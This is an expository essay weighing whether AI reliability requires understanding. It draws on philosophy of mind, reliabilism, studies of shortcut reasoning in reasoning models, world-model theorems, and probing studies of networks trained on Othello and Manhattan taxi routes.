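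Beckmann and Queloz start from this tradition and ask what structural understanding would look like inside a language model. They distinguish three tiers:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF". When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model declared that it was the bridge.
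- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts in the way that facts connect things. A model with this kind of understanding can write "Marie Curie was a physicist" because it has linked its representation of Curie to its representation of physicists, and not merely because those words often occur together.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule that covers them all. Researchers trained a small network on part of an addition table in which sums start again from zero at 113, so that 55 + 71 = 13. At first it memorised the examples and failed on all the other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. It had come to treat numbers as rotations around a circle, where 126 steps on a circle of 113 end at 13.

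A gap at each tier would produce different errors. A model with no single concept of the bridge might answer a question about it correctly in English but get it wrong in Hindi. A network with no rule for addition would fail on exactly the sums it had not seen.

However, Beckmann and Queloz also describe errors that occur despite understanding. A language model develops what they call a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which vary widely in quality and run in parallel with little central control. Some models, for example, contain a mechanism that handles the logical form of an argument correctly. They are still less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about edible fruit, because other mechanisms respond to how plausible the sentences are and outweigh the one that tracks logic. These models have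 the right mechanism and still make such errors, which is a problem for anyone who infers from the errors that a model does not understand. That inference assumes that a system that understood would not make them.

### Map pieces in a bag

In *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"* (November 2025), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth tries to describe what he feels is missing when he talks to language models. He compares them to someone with a bag of photographs, each showing a small piece of a world map. A person would assemble the pieces into one map, but a language model, he suggests, leaves them in the bag and can chain together three or four to answer a question. It would never look at the whole map and think of continental drift, or notice that some of the pieces can't fit together.

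Wentworth draws his evidence from mathematical proofs, in which he has often seen a model define a symbol one way and later use it in a way that contradicts the definition. Each part of the proof is consistent on its own, but the parts contradict each other, and the model continues anyway. Someone who wrote the proof from a single picture of why the theorem is true would be unlikely to do this, so Wentworth takes the contradiction as strong evidence that the model has no such picture.

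He is trying out a sceptic's view, and he concedes that larger models put together larger consistent pieces. He counters that people can notice and repair inconsistencies without their brains having to triple in size, though he is not very confident of this.

Many commenters on Wentworth's post argue that people are not so consistent either. One recalls a video game player who told others to build a certain item "as soon as possible" and later posted a build order that put it almost at the bottom. Another says that students and professional mathematicians often make the same kind of mistake in proofs. Millions of people must have looked at good maps without thinking of continental drift. These replies weaken the claim that models lack something every person has, but they defend the models' reliability less well. One commenter asked whether anybody would hire such inconsistent people and rely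 on them before they had learned better.

Results from 2026 suggest that AI systems can connect much more of what they know than before, but still miss some connections. OpenAI's unit distance proof linked two distant fields, algebraic number theory and plane geometry, and would have failed if a symbol had changed its meaning halfway through. But GPT-6 Astra failed to connect the missing answers in its pilot experiment for Epoch AI with the length limit it had set itself.

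Unlike Searle's argument, Wentworth's picture can be tested. One commenter proposed shuffling together the sentences of two proofs that use the same variable names and asking a model to rebuild both. If Wentworth is right, models should do unusually badly at this compared with other tasks that take people equally long.

### A dilemma about understanding and reliability

Anyone who argues that language models are unreliable because they do not understand has to say what "understand" means, and the obvious definitions cause problems. One is to treat understanding as independent of behaviour, as Searle does. Searle's Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker without understanding Chinese. Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table, would answer just as well. But if understanding makes no difference to what a system does, a lack of it can't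 explain the system's errors.

Suppose that understanding something means performing dependably in new cases. Some philosophers come close to this view, such as Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021), who argue that when we say someone understands, we always do mean, and should mean, that the person has certain relevant abilities. The claim that a system without understanding cannot be reliable in new cases is then nearly true by definition, and so uninformative. An airline that wanted to know whether a chatbot understood its fare rules would have to test it on new fares, and once it had the results, it would not need to ask separately about understanding.

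People can easily switch between the two meanings when new results appear. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each, without paired translations. They write that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone. But they add that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding. That may be true of translation, but if sceptics said the same about every task that a model mastered, no success could count against their view, and they could no longer cite failures in its favour.

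To avoid the dilemma, a sceptic must describe an internal organisation that researchers could detect without counting the system's errors, and must say which errors will follow from it. The network that learned to add on a circle shows that this is possible. Researchers disabled parts of it at different points in training to measure separately how well it did with its memorised sums and with its general rule. They found that the rule had formed before accuracy on new sums peaked, which happened only as the memorised material faded, and they could not have learned this from the test scores alone.

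The work of Wentworth, together with that of Beckmann and Queloz, suggests that language models contain many local rules and partial pictures but nothing that reliably reconciles them. If so, errors should become more common as a task requires more pieces to agree, even when each piece is easy. This claim could be false, or it could be true of one generation of models but not the next.

It would still not show that such a system *cannot* be reliable. The addition table in the experiment has 113 × 113, or 12,769, entries, and a network that had memorised them all would get every sum right without grasping any principle. A sceptic therefore has to limit the claim to operating ranges too large or too changeable for stored answers to cover. The sceptic also has to show that nothing else, including a checker outside the model, could make up for the missing connections.

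## Cases of reliable performance without understanding

A thermometer is reliable without understanding heat or checking its own readings. The liquid in the tube expands as it warms, so its height follows the temperature. This is a counterexample to the general claim that nothing can be reliable unless it understands or evaluates what it produces, a premise of the argument that language models must be unreliable. Thermometers work only under certain conditions, since mercury freezes at about −39 °C and direct sunlight makes the reading too high, but people depend on them within those limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Armstrong used the thermometer as a model of knowledge in 1973, comparing a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature.

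A pocket calculator does more than a thermometer, which has one simple job. It is reliable across more cases than anyone could prepare for in advance, which is where a sceptic might say understanding becomes necessary. With eight digits, it can add 10^16 different pairs of numbers. Checking one pair a second would take more than 300 million years, so nearly every sum that people trust it with has never been tested. It gets them right because its circuits apply the same carrying procedure to every column. If applying a general procedure correctly is already a kind of understanding, then pocket calculators understand arithmetic, and the sceptic would have a hard time denying that kind of understanding to language models.

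Chess was once a favourite example of a task that requires insight. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined some 200 million positions a second, scored them with a formula and picked the move that led to the best score against the best replies. According to Quanta Magazine, it was hard in the 1990s to imagine that brute-force search could win such a match. Deep Blue could not have played draughts, but it played chess reliably enough to beat nearly everyone.

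Unlike these devices, Google's AlphaFold learned its rules from protein structures that biologists had measured. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that it relies on complex statistical associations and added, "We don't know what they are, but they seem to work." Biologists came to trust it largely through blind tests on proteins whose structures laboratories had worked out but not yet published. It is a less clear case of reliability without understanding, since researchers may yet find that it has learned some of the physics of folding, but biologists could use its predictions before that question was settled.

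### A table of every conversation

Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up its replies, can hold a conversation, which none of these devices can do. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes how a very large team with a very large grant might build it. The team lists every string of sentences that people could type in an hour with one party's contributions all sensible. When a person types a sentence, A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. To give the replies a consistent personality, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can talk sensibly for an hour about anything.

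Block was attacking the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly, whatever goes on inside. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. The example shows only that sensible conversation without understanding is conceivable, and being sensible is a lower standard than being reliable. Aunt Bertha may converse sensibly and still be wrong about the freezing point of mercury. A table recorded last year also contains nothing about this week's news. Block replies that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. That is fair in a test of intelligence, but a bank couldn't use such a machine to quote today's interest rates.

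The size of the table is what separates Blockhead from any real system. Block borrows an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation has perhaps 100 sentences, which gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, strings. He also describes a more economical version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with just one reply to each thing the person might say. Only the person's remarks then multiply the possibilities. On his figures, conversations of different lengths would need roughly the following numbers of entries:

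| Exchanges (one remark and one reply) | List of all strings | Tree with one reply per remark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^30 | 10^15 |
| 2 | 10^60 | 10^30 |
| 3 | 10^90 | 10^45 |
| 6 | 10^180 | 10^90 |
| 50 (about an hour) | 10^1500 | 10^750 |

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If each entry took one atom, the list would run out of atoms in the third exchange and the tree in the sixth.

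A language model is too small to store even the 10^15 replies in the table's smallest entry. At 100 bytes per sentence, they would take up 10^17 bytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10^12 bytes, which is 50,000 times less. People also open with much longer text, such as contracts and computer programs. A model that responds sensibly to most of this can't be looking up complete replies, so it must compute them from something far more compact.

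That does not settle whether the compact mechanism counts as understanding, since it could consist of general rules, shortcuts that mostly work, or both. Beckmann and Queloz point out that when a small network stops memorising and starts getting unseen cases right, its internal complexity usually falls, as if it had discarded its list of examples. Block thought tricks might be enough for a machine that only had to do as well as most people. Real people misread sentences, get bored and free-associate, so such a machine might manage with a fairly small number of stored conversations and some stock responses. On that view, tables and tricks become less adequate as the required reliability rises.

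### Competence without comprehension

Many organisms perform competently without knowing what they are doing, which Daniel Dennett calls competence without comprehension. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest and so gets all the food its foster parents bring, but it does not need to know that this is the reason for its behaviour. The larva of the caddis fly makes a sieve for catching food in water. *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) compares the sieve to a lobster trap, which has similar features for similar reasons. The makers of lobster traps have thought about most of those reasons and can explain them. Nobody had to think about the reasons for the sieve's features, because natural selection preserved the designs that caught more food.

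Dennett finds the same idea in the work of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. Before Turing, "computers" were people employed to calculate. Many were women with degrees, and they knew what arithmetic was. Turing saw that the job didn't require this understanding, and that a machine could do it perfectly by following simple instructions.

Dennett also applies the point to reliability. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that if human minds evolved without guidance, nobody should expect them to be good at finding the truth. Dennett answers that hearts are highly reliable pumps, and that eyes and ears are highly reliable sources of information, because animals with accurate senses generally fare better than animals with inaccurate ones. The argument would be circular if the theory of evolution were the only evidence that the senses are accurate, but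 biologists have measured the eagle's sight and the owl's hearing independently.

The phrase gives less support to people who are sure that language models understand nothing. Dennett warns that as a competence "grows and grows", denying that it involves any comprehension becomes less persuasive. He sees no sharp line between the cuckoo and the human adult, only many kinds of partial understanding that everyday language describes poorly. A sceptic who cites the cuckoo to show that impressive behaviour can be mindless also grants that mindless behaviour can be dependable. If the competence grows to cover most of what a person can do, the comparison with the cuckoo becomes doubtful.

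### The understanding of the designer

One objection to these examples is that the people who made the systems understood the tasks. Engineers who knew arithmetic designed the calculator, and chess masters helped to tune Deep Blue. Block makes the same point about his own machine. If it makes a clever pun, its programmers can say which of them thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whose brilliant chess is no evidence that he can play. The sceptic can therefore weaken the premise to require only that either the reliable system or its makers understand the task.

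Block doesn't think this holds for every machine. He writes that if engineers gave a machine the means to learn and solve problems, the intelligence it showed would belong to the machine, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents. Dennett's examples are an even bigger problem for the weakened premise, because nobody designed the cuckoo.

A trained network lies somewhere in between. Its engineers understand the training method but not most of the rules the network learns. The researchers whose small network learned to add on a circle had not planned that method and had to discover it afterwards. Training does much of the designer's job by repeatedly keeping parameter changes that reduce errors. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument that this is a form of selection that gives a network's internal states functions, so that a state selected for representing one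 bridge is in error when it responds to another. People's understanding still enters indirectly, because people wrote the training text, measured the protein structures and decided which answers to reward.

Selection is a weaker guarantee than design in one respect, because it can act only on conditions that have occurred, whereas a designer can think about conditions that haven't. Newly hatched sea turtles find the water by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon, which worked well until people put street lamps behind beaches. An engineer who understood why the rule worked would have expected the lamps to cause trouble. But designers miss things too. In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong because five entries were missing from a table inside the chip. The chip's designers understood division but still made the mistake, and testing didn't catch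 it, so Intel had to replace the chips.

### Being reliable and being entitled to rely

A process can be reliable even when nobody has reason to think so. Philosophers disagree about whether reliability alone is enough to justify a belief. The best-known theory on which it is enough is Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman set out to explain why people ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others not. In its simplest form, his theory is that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works or even that it is reliable. Goldman illustrates the value of such a process with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is only luck.

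Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the case of Norman, who is clairvoyant. Norman's power is completely reliable under the right conditions, but he has no evidence that such powers exist or that he has one. One day his power leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York City. BonJour thinks it is irrational for Norman to hold this belief, because from Norman's point of view it came from nowhere. In a similar case from Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants in Mr Truetemp's head an accurate thermometer that gives him thoughts about the temperature. He accepts these thoughts without wondering why he has them, and he is always right, but Lehrer denies that he *knows* the temperature.

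Someone who believes whatever a chatbot says, without any idea of how often it is right, is much like Norman. The chatbot may be excellent, but the user is just lucky if it is. However, neither case shows that the user needs to understand how the chatbot works. If the surgeon told Truetemp about the implant and let him compare his thoughts about the temperature with a wall thermometer for a month, Truetemp could then reasonably rely on them while knowing no more about the electronics than before. Before the comparison, he lacked evidence that the process was reliable.

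Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed a version of reliabilism around this kind of evidence. Computer simulations take too many steps for anyone to follow, so nobody could trust their results if trust required checking every step. Under Durán and Formanek's theory, computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing the results when the simulation is a reliable process. They list four sources of reliability. The strongest is verification and validation, which means checking that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve and that its results agree with measurements. Another is robustness analysis, which tests whether models with different structures give the same result. The other two are the history of successes and failures, and expert judgment, which they consider weak on its own.

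Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman by adding that a researcher who relies on one of these methods must also be able to give reasons for trusting it. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from random arrangements of households. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, the results are worthless however good the rest of the simulation is. Each reason may need a further reason, and they admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

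Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to algorithms more broadly. Language models fit it only in part. Developers can validate a model by comparing its answers with known ones, but no one can verify an airline chatbot's code against its equations for fares, because it contains none. Agreement between several models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent simulations, because the models have learned from much of the same text and may repeat its mistakes. A model's history of successes often belongs to a version the company has since replaced.

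Critics also question whether a good record is enough when a single failure can ruin someone's life. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that one sufficiently grave error, such as a face-recognition program identifying an innocent person as a criminal, can be a reason to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if it hardly affects the statistics. It seems clearer to separate how often a program makes errors from how much harm an error does. On this view, the program is as accurate as it was before, but the police should not arrest people based on its output alone. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* similarly argues that people responsible for such systems may not simply assume that the results are correct, because mistakes have moral and legal consequences.

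In *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026), Angjelin Hila, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, warns of "radical epistemic externalism", a condition in which people depend on results that are reliably true but that nobody needs to understand. His sharpest example is a proof by AI that software has certified as correct. Relying on such proofs would be a loss for mathematicians, who want to know why theorems are true. But the condition is not new. Dennett observes that one of the most valuable features of language is that people can pass on information they don't really understand, and most patients rely on such information when they take their medicine.

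### One answer, several kinds of process

Reliabilism also has a technical difficulty that anyone who evaluates a chatbot will face. Reliability is a property of a type of process, because only a type has a success rate. But any particular answer comes from a process that belongs to many types at once, and these may have very different success rates. Conee and Feldman argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that the theory is incomplete until it specifies which type counts.

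Suppose that an airline has graded 1,000 of its chatbot's answers, and that a customer now asks whether she can claim a bereavement discount after she has flown. The chatbot says yes. The airline could class that answer in any of these ways:

| Type of answer | Right in the sample | Share right | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything the chatbot tells customers | 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93% to 96% |
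| Answers about refunds and discounts | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| Answers about discounts claimed after the flight | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |

All three figures are correct, and the customer's answer belongs to all three types. The airline would prefer to advertise the first figure. The third matters more to the customer, but it is based on only ten answers, so the true reliability is very uncertain. The narrowest type, her exact question on that exact day, has only one member, so its reliability is either 100% or 0%.

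Philosophers have proposed using common sense, science or the context of the question to choose the type. In practice, stating an operating range partly settles the choice, because it commits the airline in advance to a class of questions. The problem remains, since every range contains narrower ones. Knowing how the chatbot produces its answers can help. If its mistakes come from one outdated page of the airline's rules, the relevant type is "answers based on that page", which may cover questions that don't look alike to a customer. Without such knowledge, a tester has to guess which past answers resemble the new one in the respects that affect how the system answers.

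### The right answer for the wrong reason

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture she gave at a 2025 conference, Mitchell says that AI systems often score well on tests for the wrong reasons. They use shortcuts, which are rules that rely on some accidental feature of the test. A shortcut works only while that feature accompanies the right answers. A tester who sees only the score can't tell when the shortcut will fail, so can't predict how the system will do elsewhere.

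Her model for investigating this is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 found his abilities genuine, and he performed even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been using tiny changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping. He was fairly reliable, but only on questions to which somebody present already knew the answer.

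*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), from Mitchell's group, looked for shortcuts of this kind in three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It tested them on 480 puzzles built around simple concepts such as "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as text, with the colours coded as numbers from 0 to 9, and had to state their rule as well as produce the grid. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour code, and removing the first two. That rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong grid on the test. In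 another puzzle, the task was to return the colour in the middle. Claude sorted the values that appeared least often and returned the second smallest, which happened to be right.

With a moderate reasoning budget and the ability to run Python code, o3 produced the correct grid in 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. But for about 27% of its correct grids, o3 stated a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% for people. Beger and colleagues found that the grids matched the stated rules more than 90% of the time, so the rules were probably a fair guide to how the models had solved the puzzles.

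The comparison with people is less certain than these percentages suggest. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those were unintended, the human figure would rise to about a quarter, close to o3's. People's rules did mention objects and shapes much more often, which counts against that possibility. People also saw pictures instead of numbers, so they could not have used the number codes. The study didn't include any model newer than these three.

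It also found the opposite mismatch. When the models received the puzzles as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%, often because the models misjudged the size of the grid. Scores based only on the grids can therefore understate how often a model finds the right rule, and finding it did not make o3 reliable at producing the correct grid.

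The reply to Mitchell is that testing can establish that a system is reliable even if no one knows why it is. If a system fails at a rate f, its chance of passing n randomly chosen tests in a row is (1 − f)^n, which is about 5% when f is 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, whether it relies on deep principles, a lookup table or the colour codes. This calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases in which people will use the system. Clever Hans would have passed 3,000 tests set by people who knew the answers, but those tests would not have shown that he could answer questions from people who didn't.

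Checking each answer, as mathematicians did with the unit distance proof, avoids even that assumption. Beger and colleagues themselves say that reasoning unlike a human's can be desirable when scientists want to find new patterns in protein data. A laboratory can test a prediction based on such a pattern before anyone relies on it.

Her argument is strongest where people can neither check the answers nor sample the conditions of use beforehand. A company that starts using a support chatbot in a new country has no random sample of the questions customers will ask there. If it learned that the chatbot had been relying on how customers at home usually phrase complaints, it would have good reason to expect trouble, even if the chatbot had never made a mistake. If it found that the chatbot applied the actual rules, it would have some reason for confidence, though the new country might have different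 rules.

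## Whether reliability in new conditions requires an internal model

A support chatbot that serves customers in a new country as well as it served its previous customers might be lucky, or it might have learned how refunds and fares work. Several theorems show that, under stated assumptions, any system that performs well across a wide enough range of conditions must carry accurate information about how its environment works. These theorems are the best available support for linking reliability to something like understanding, because they hold for systems of any design. They do not prove that every such system has a world model, meaning an internal representation of how some domain works that the system uses to produce its outputs.

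### The good regulator theorem

The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper called *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator, such as a thermostat, responds to the state of a system in order to keep some outcome steady. Let S be the state, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises the theorem, a good regulator minimises H(Z), the Shannon entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Among the regulators that reach this minimum, the simplest ones always give the same response to the same state:

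R = h(S)

The reason is that mixing two responses with different outcomes never makes the outcome more predictable than sticking to the better one. Switching between two responses with the same outcome is needlessly complicated.

Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system because h maps states to responses. But h can be constant. A valve that is always shut keeps the flow at zero whatever the pressure upstream, so it is a perfect regulator, even though its "model" maps every pressure to the same response. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a desirable outcome either. A heating system that holds a bedroom at exactly 50 °C is perfectly predictable, but the room is far too hot.

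The theorem also covers fewer regulators than its title claims. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that it applies only to those that are not "unnecessarily complex", and proves a version that covers every good regulator by using a different definition of a model, one that allows the model to be trivial. People still take the original title at face value. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, denies that the theorem has anything to do with consciousness but fully accepts that it makes internal models necessary for regulation, which is true only in a sense of "model" that includes the shut valve.

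### Recovering a causal model from choices

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a more demanding result about an agent whose payoff depends on both its decision and several variables in its environment, some of which cause others. Conditions change when someone intervenes on these variables, such as by fixing one at a particular value. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't practise under the new conditions. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a different treatment, and who can't experiment on them to learn its effects.

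The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the payoff, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Under these assumptions, it holds for all but a few finely tuned problems. If an agent decides optimally under every such intervention and every random mixture of them, its decisions are enough to identify the whole network of causes that affect the payoff, including the probabilities.

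A small problem with two causes shows how this works. A driver has to choose between a bridge and a ferry before she can see the road. The road to the bridge may be icy, and the bridge may be closed. Choosing the bridge saves her the following number of minutes compared with the ferry:

| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Icy road | 20 | −60 |
| Clear road | 30 | −50 |

An observer knows these payoffs but not whether ice causes closures. Let p be the probability that the bridge closes if a burst water main ices the road. The bridge then saves 20(1 − p) − 60p minutes on average, or 20 − 80p. Now someone tells the driver that a main has burst with probability q, and that otherwise a crew has cleared the road and made sure the bridge is open. The bridge's average advantage becomes

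q(20 − 80p) + 30(1 − q)

She should take the bridge if this is positive and the ferry if it is negative. The observer varies q and watches for the point where she switches. If she switches at q = 0.6, the expression must be zero there, so p = 0.5. A similar series of choices might show that the bridge closes only 10% of the time when a crew has cleared the road. Ice must then cause closures, directly or indirectly. If cold weather had merely caused both, a burst main would have made no difference.

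Real agents make mistakes. Richens and Everitt measure these by regret, the average payoff an agent loses compared with the best possible decision. If the driver's regret is at most 1 minute, she might switch anywhere between q = 0.58 and q = 0.62, and the observer's estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.52. If her regret is at most 5 minutes, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.63. In general, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, and the model may omit weak causal links.

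Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to decide well under all these changes. They conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean learning a causal model.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem about new goals instead of changed conditions. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. An agent has a failure rate of δ if,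 for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can compute an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof again relies on a switching point. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with an unknown probability. Its goal is to push 100 times and have the door open either at most r times or more than r times, and it can choose which to attempt. Richens and colleagues construct such goals so that the agent's choice of action shows which alternative it is attempting. When r is small, "more than r" is more likely to succeed. As r rises, a perfect agent switches to "at most r" once r reaches the median number of openings. If the robot switches at 70, the door opens about 70% of the time.

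For an event with probability 0.5, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Goal depth | No failures | 50% failure rate | 90% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

The bound of 0.71 is useless, since an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. But even an agent with a 90% failure rate must carry quite accurate information if that rate holds for very long goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the maximum error for an agent that never fails at a depth of 10,001 is 0.00014, which is more than the probability itself. The theorem therefore allows an agent to treat such an event as impossible, which could be serious if the event is a fire.

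Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need an internal model. They have to choose the best action in each state, but they don't have to estimate how likely it is to work.

The theorem assumes that the agent has a limited failure rate on *every* goal, which is unrealistic. Richens and colleagues therefore also trained agents that failed completely at some goals, in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model from these agents, and its average error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that act partly at random, though the model recovered from partly random agents is worse.

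Together, the two theorems imply that coping with changed conditions requires more knowledge than coping with new goals. A driver who only gets new destinations needs to know how often ice and bridge closures occur together. If water mains start to burst, she also needs to know whether ice causes the closures.

### What the theorems leave open

A system that lacks the required information must fail somewhere in the range the theorems cover. The sceptic's premise that nothing can be reliable without understanding is therefore true in a restricted form. But the range is very wide, including interventions on every relevant variable in one case and long goals of many kinds in the other. An airline chatbot that only answers questions about one table of fares faces a far narrower range. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to reveal some causal knowledge, but less than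 the full network.

Richens and colleagues infer from the theorems that no agent, human or machine, can guarantee success at long tasks in an environment that nobody can learn to model accurately.

An observer may be able to recover a model from an agent's choices even if no such model exists inside the agent. A stranger could make the driver's decision by following a card that reads "Take the ferry if the chance of a burst main is above 60%." The card and the payoffs imply that ice closes the bridge half the time, but the stranger may know nothing about bridges. A complete table of right actions, like Blockhead's table of replies, would satisfy both theorems. Richens and colleagues accept this. They prove that the agent's policy, the rule linking its situation and goal to its actions, contains the information, but they do not claim that the agent uses a model to plan. *An Introduction to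 World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy can be regarded as containing a world model.

If information in the policy counted as understanding, the sceptic would be right that broad reliability requires understanding, but only because behaviour would then define it. A more interesting possibility is that networks compute their answers from a compact internal model, because they are too small to store a complete table of answers. Researchers have to examine the networks' internal workings to find out whether this is so.

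### A network that tracks an Othello board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on records of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The network was given only the names of squares in the order of play, with no rules or information about a board, and had to predict the next square. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began on C5, one of the four possible openings, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

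The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Their best probe misclassified only 1.7% of the squares on the board, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe applied to an untrained network.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations until the probe read a board with one disc altered. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to do this. The network records discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, and adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations flips a disc from one to the other. This reduced the average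 number of errors in the network's list of moves, compared with the altered board, from 2.72 to 0.10. The result meets the standard of Beckmann and Queloz, who count a feature as a representation only if it helps to cause the behaviour it is meant to explain.

The network also seems to use a method that does not depend on the complete board. Nanda and colleagues checked how early in the network's computation they could read the complete board and the full list of legal moves. From about the middle of the game, they could often read the legal moves before the board, and this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, the empty squares are more likely to all be legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Altering the network's internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

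### Taxi routes through Manhattan

On its own, predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. They propose testing whether a network treats different histories the same way when they lead to the same position.

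Researchers trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, each giving a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. A network trained on the shortest routes chose a legal next turn nearly every time, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. But it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on a test of whether it allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%.

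A network trained on random wanderings did much better, and 97% of its routes were valid even when half the turns were random. The share of valid routes fell sharply only under heavier interference, to 51% when the researchers forced the network to take its lowest-ranked legal turn three-quarters of the time. The street map they reconstructed from its routes had streets that supposedly ran north-west but pointed east, and others that would have needed flyovers. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the real map.

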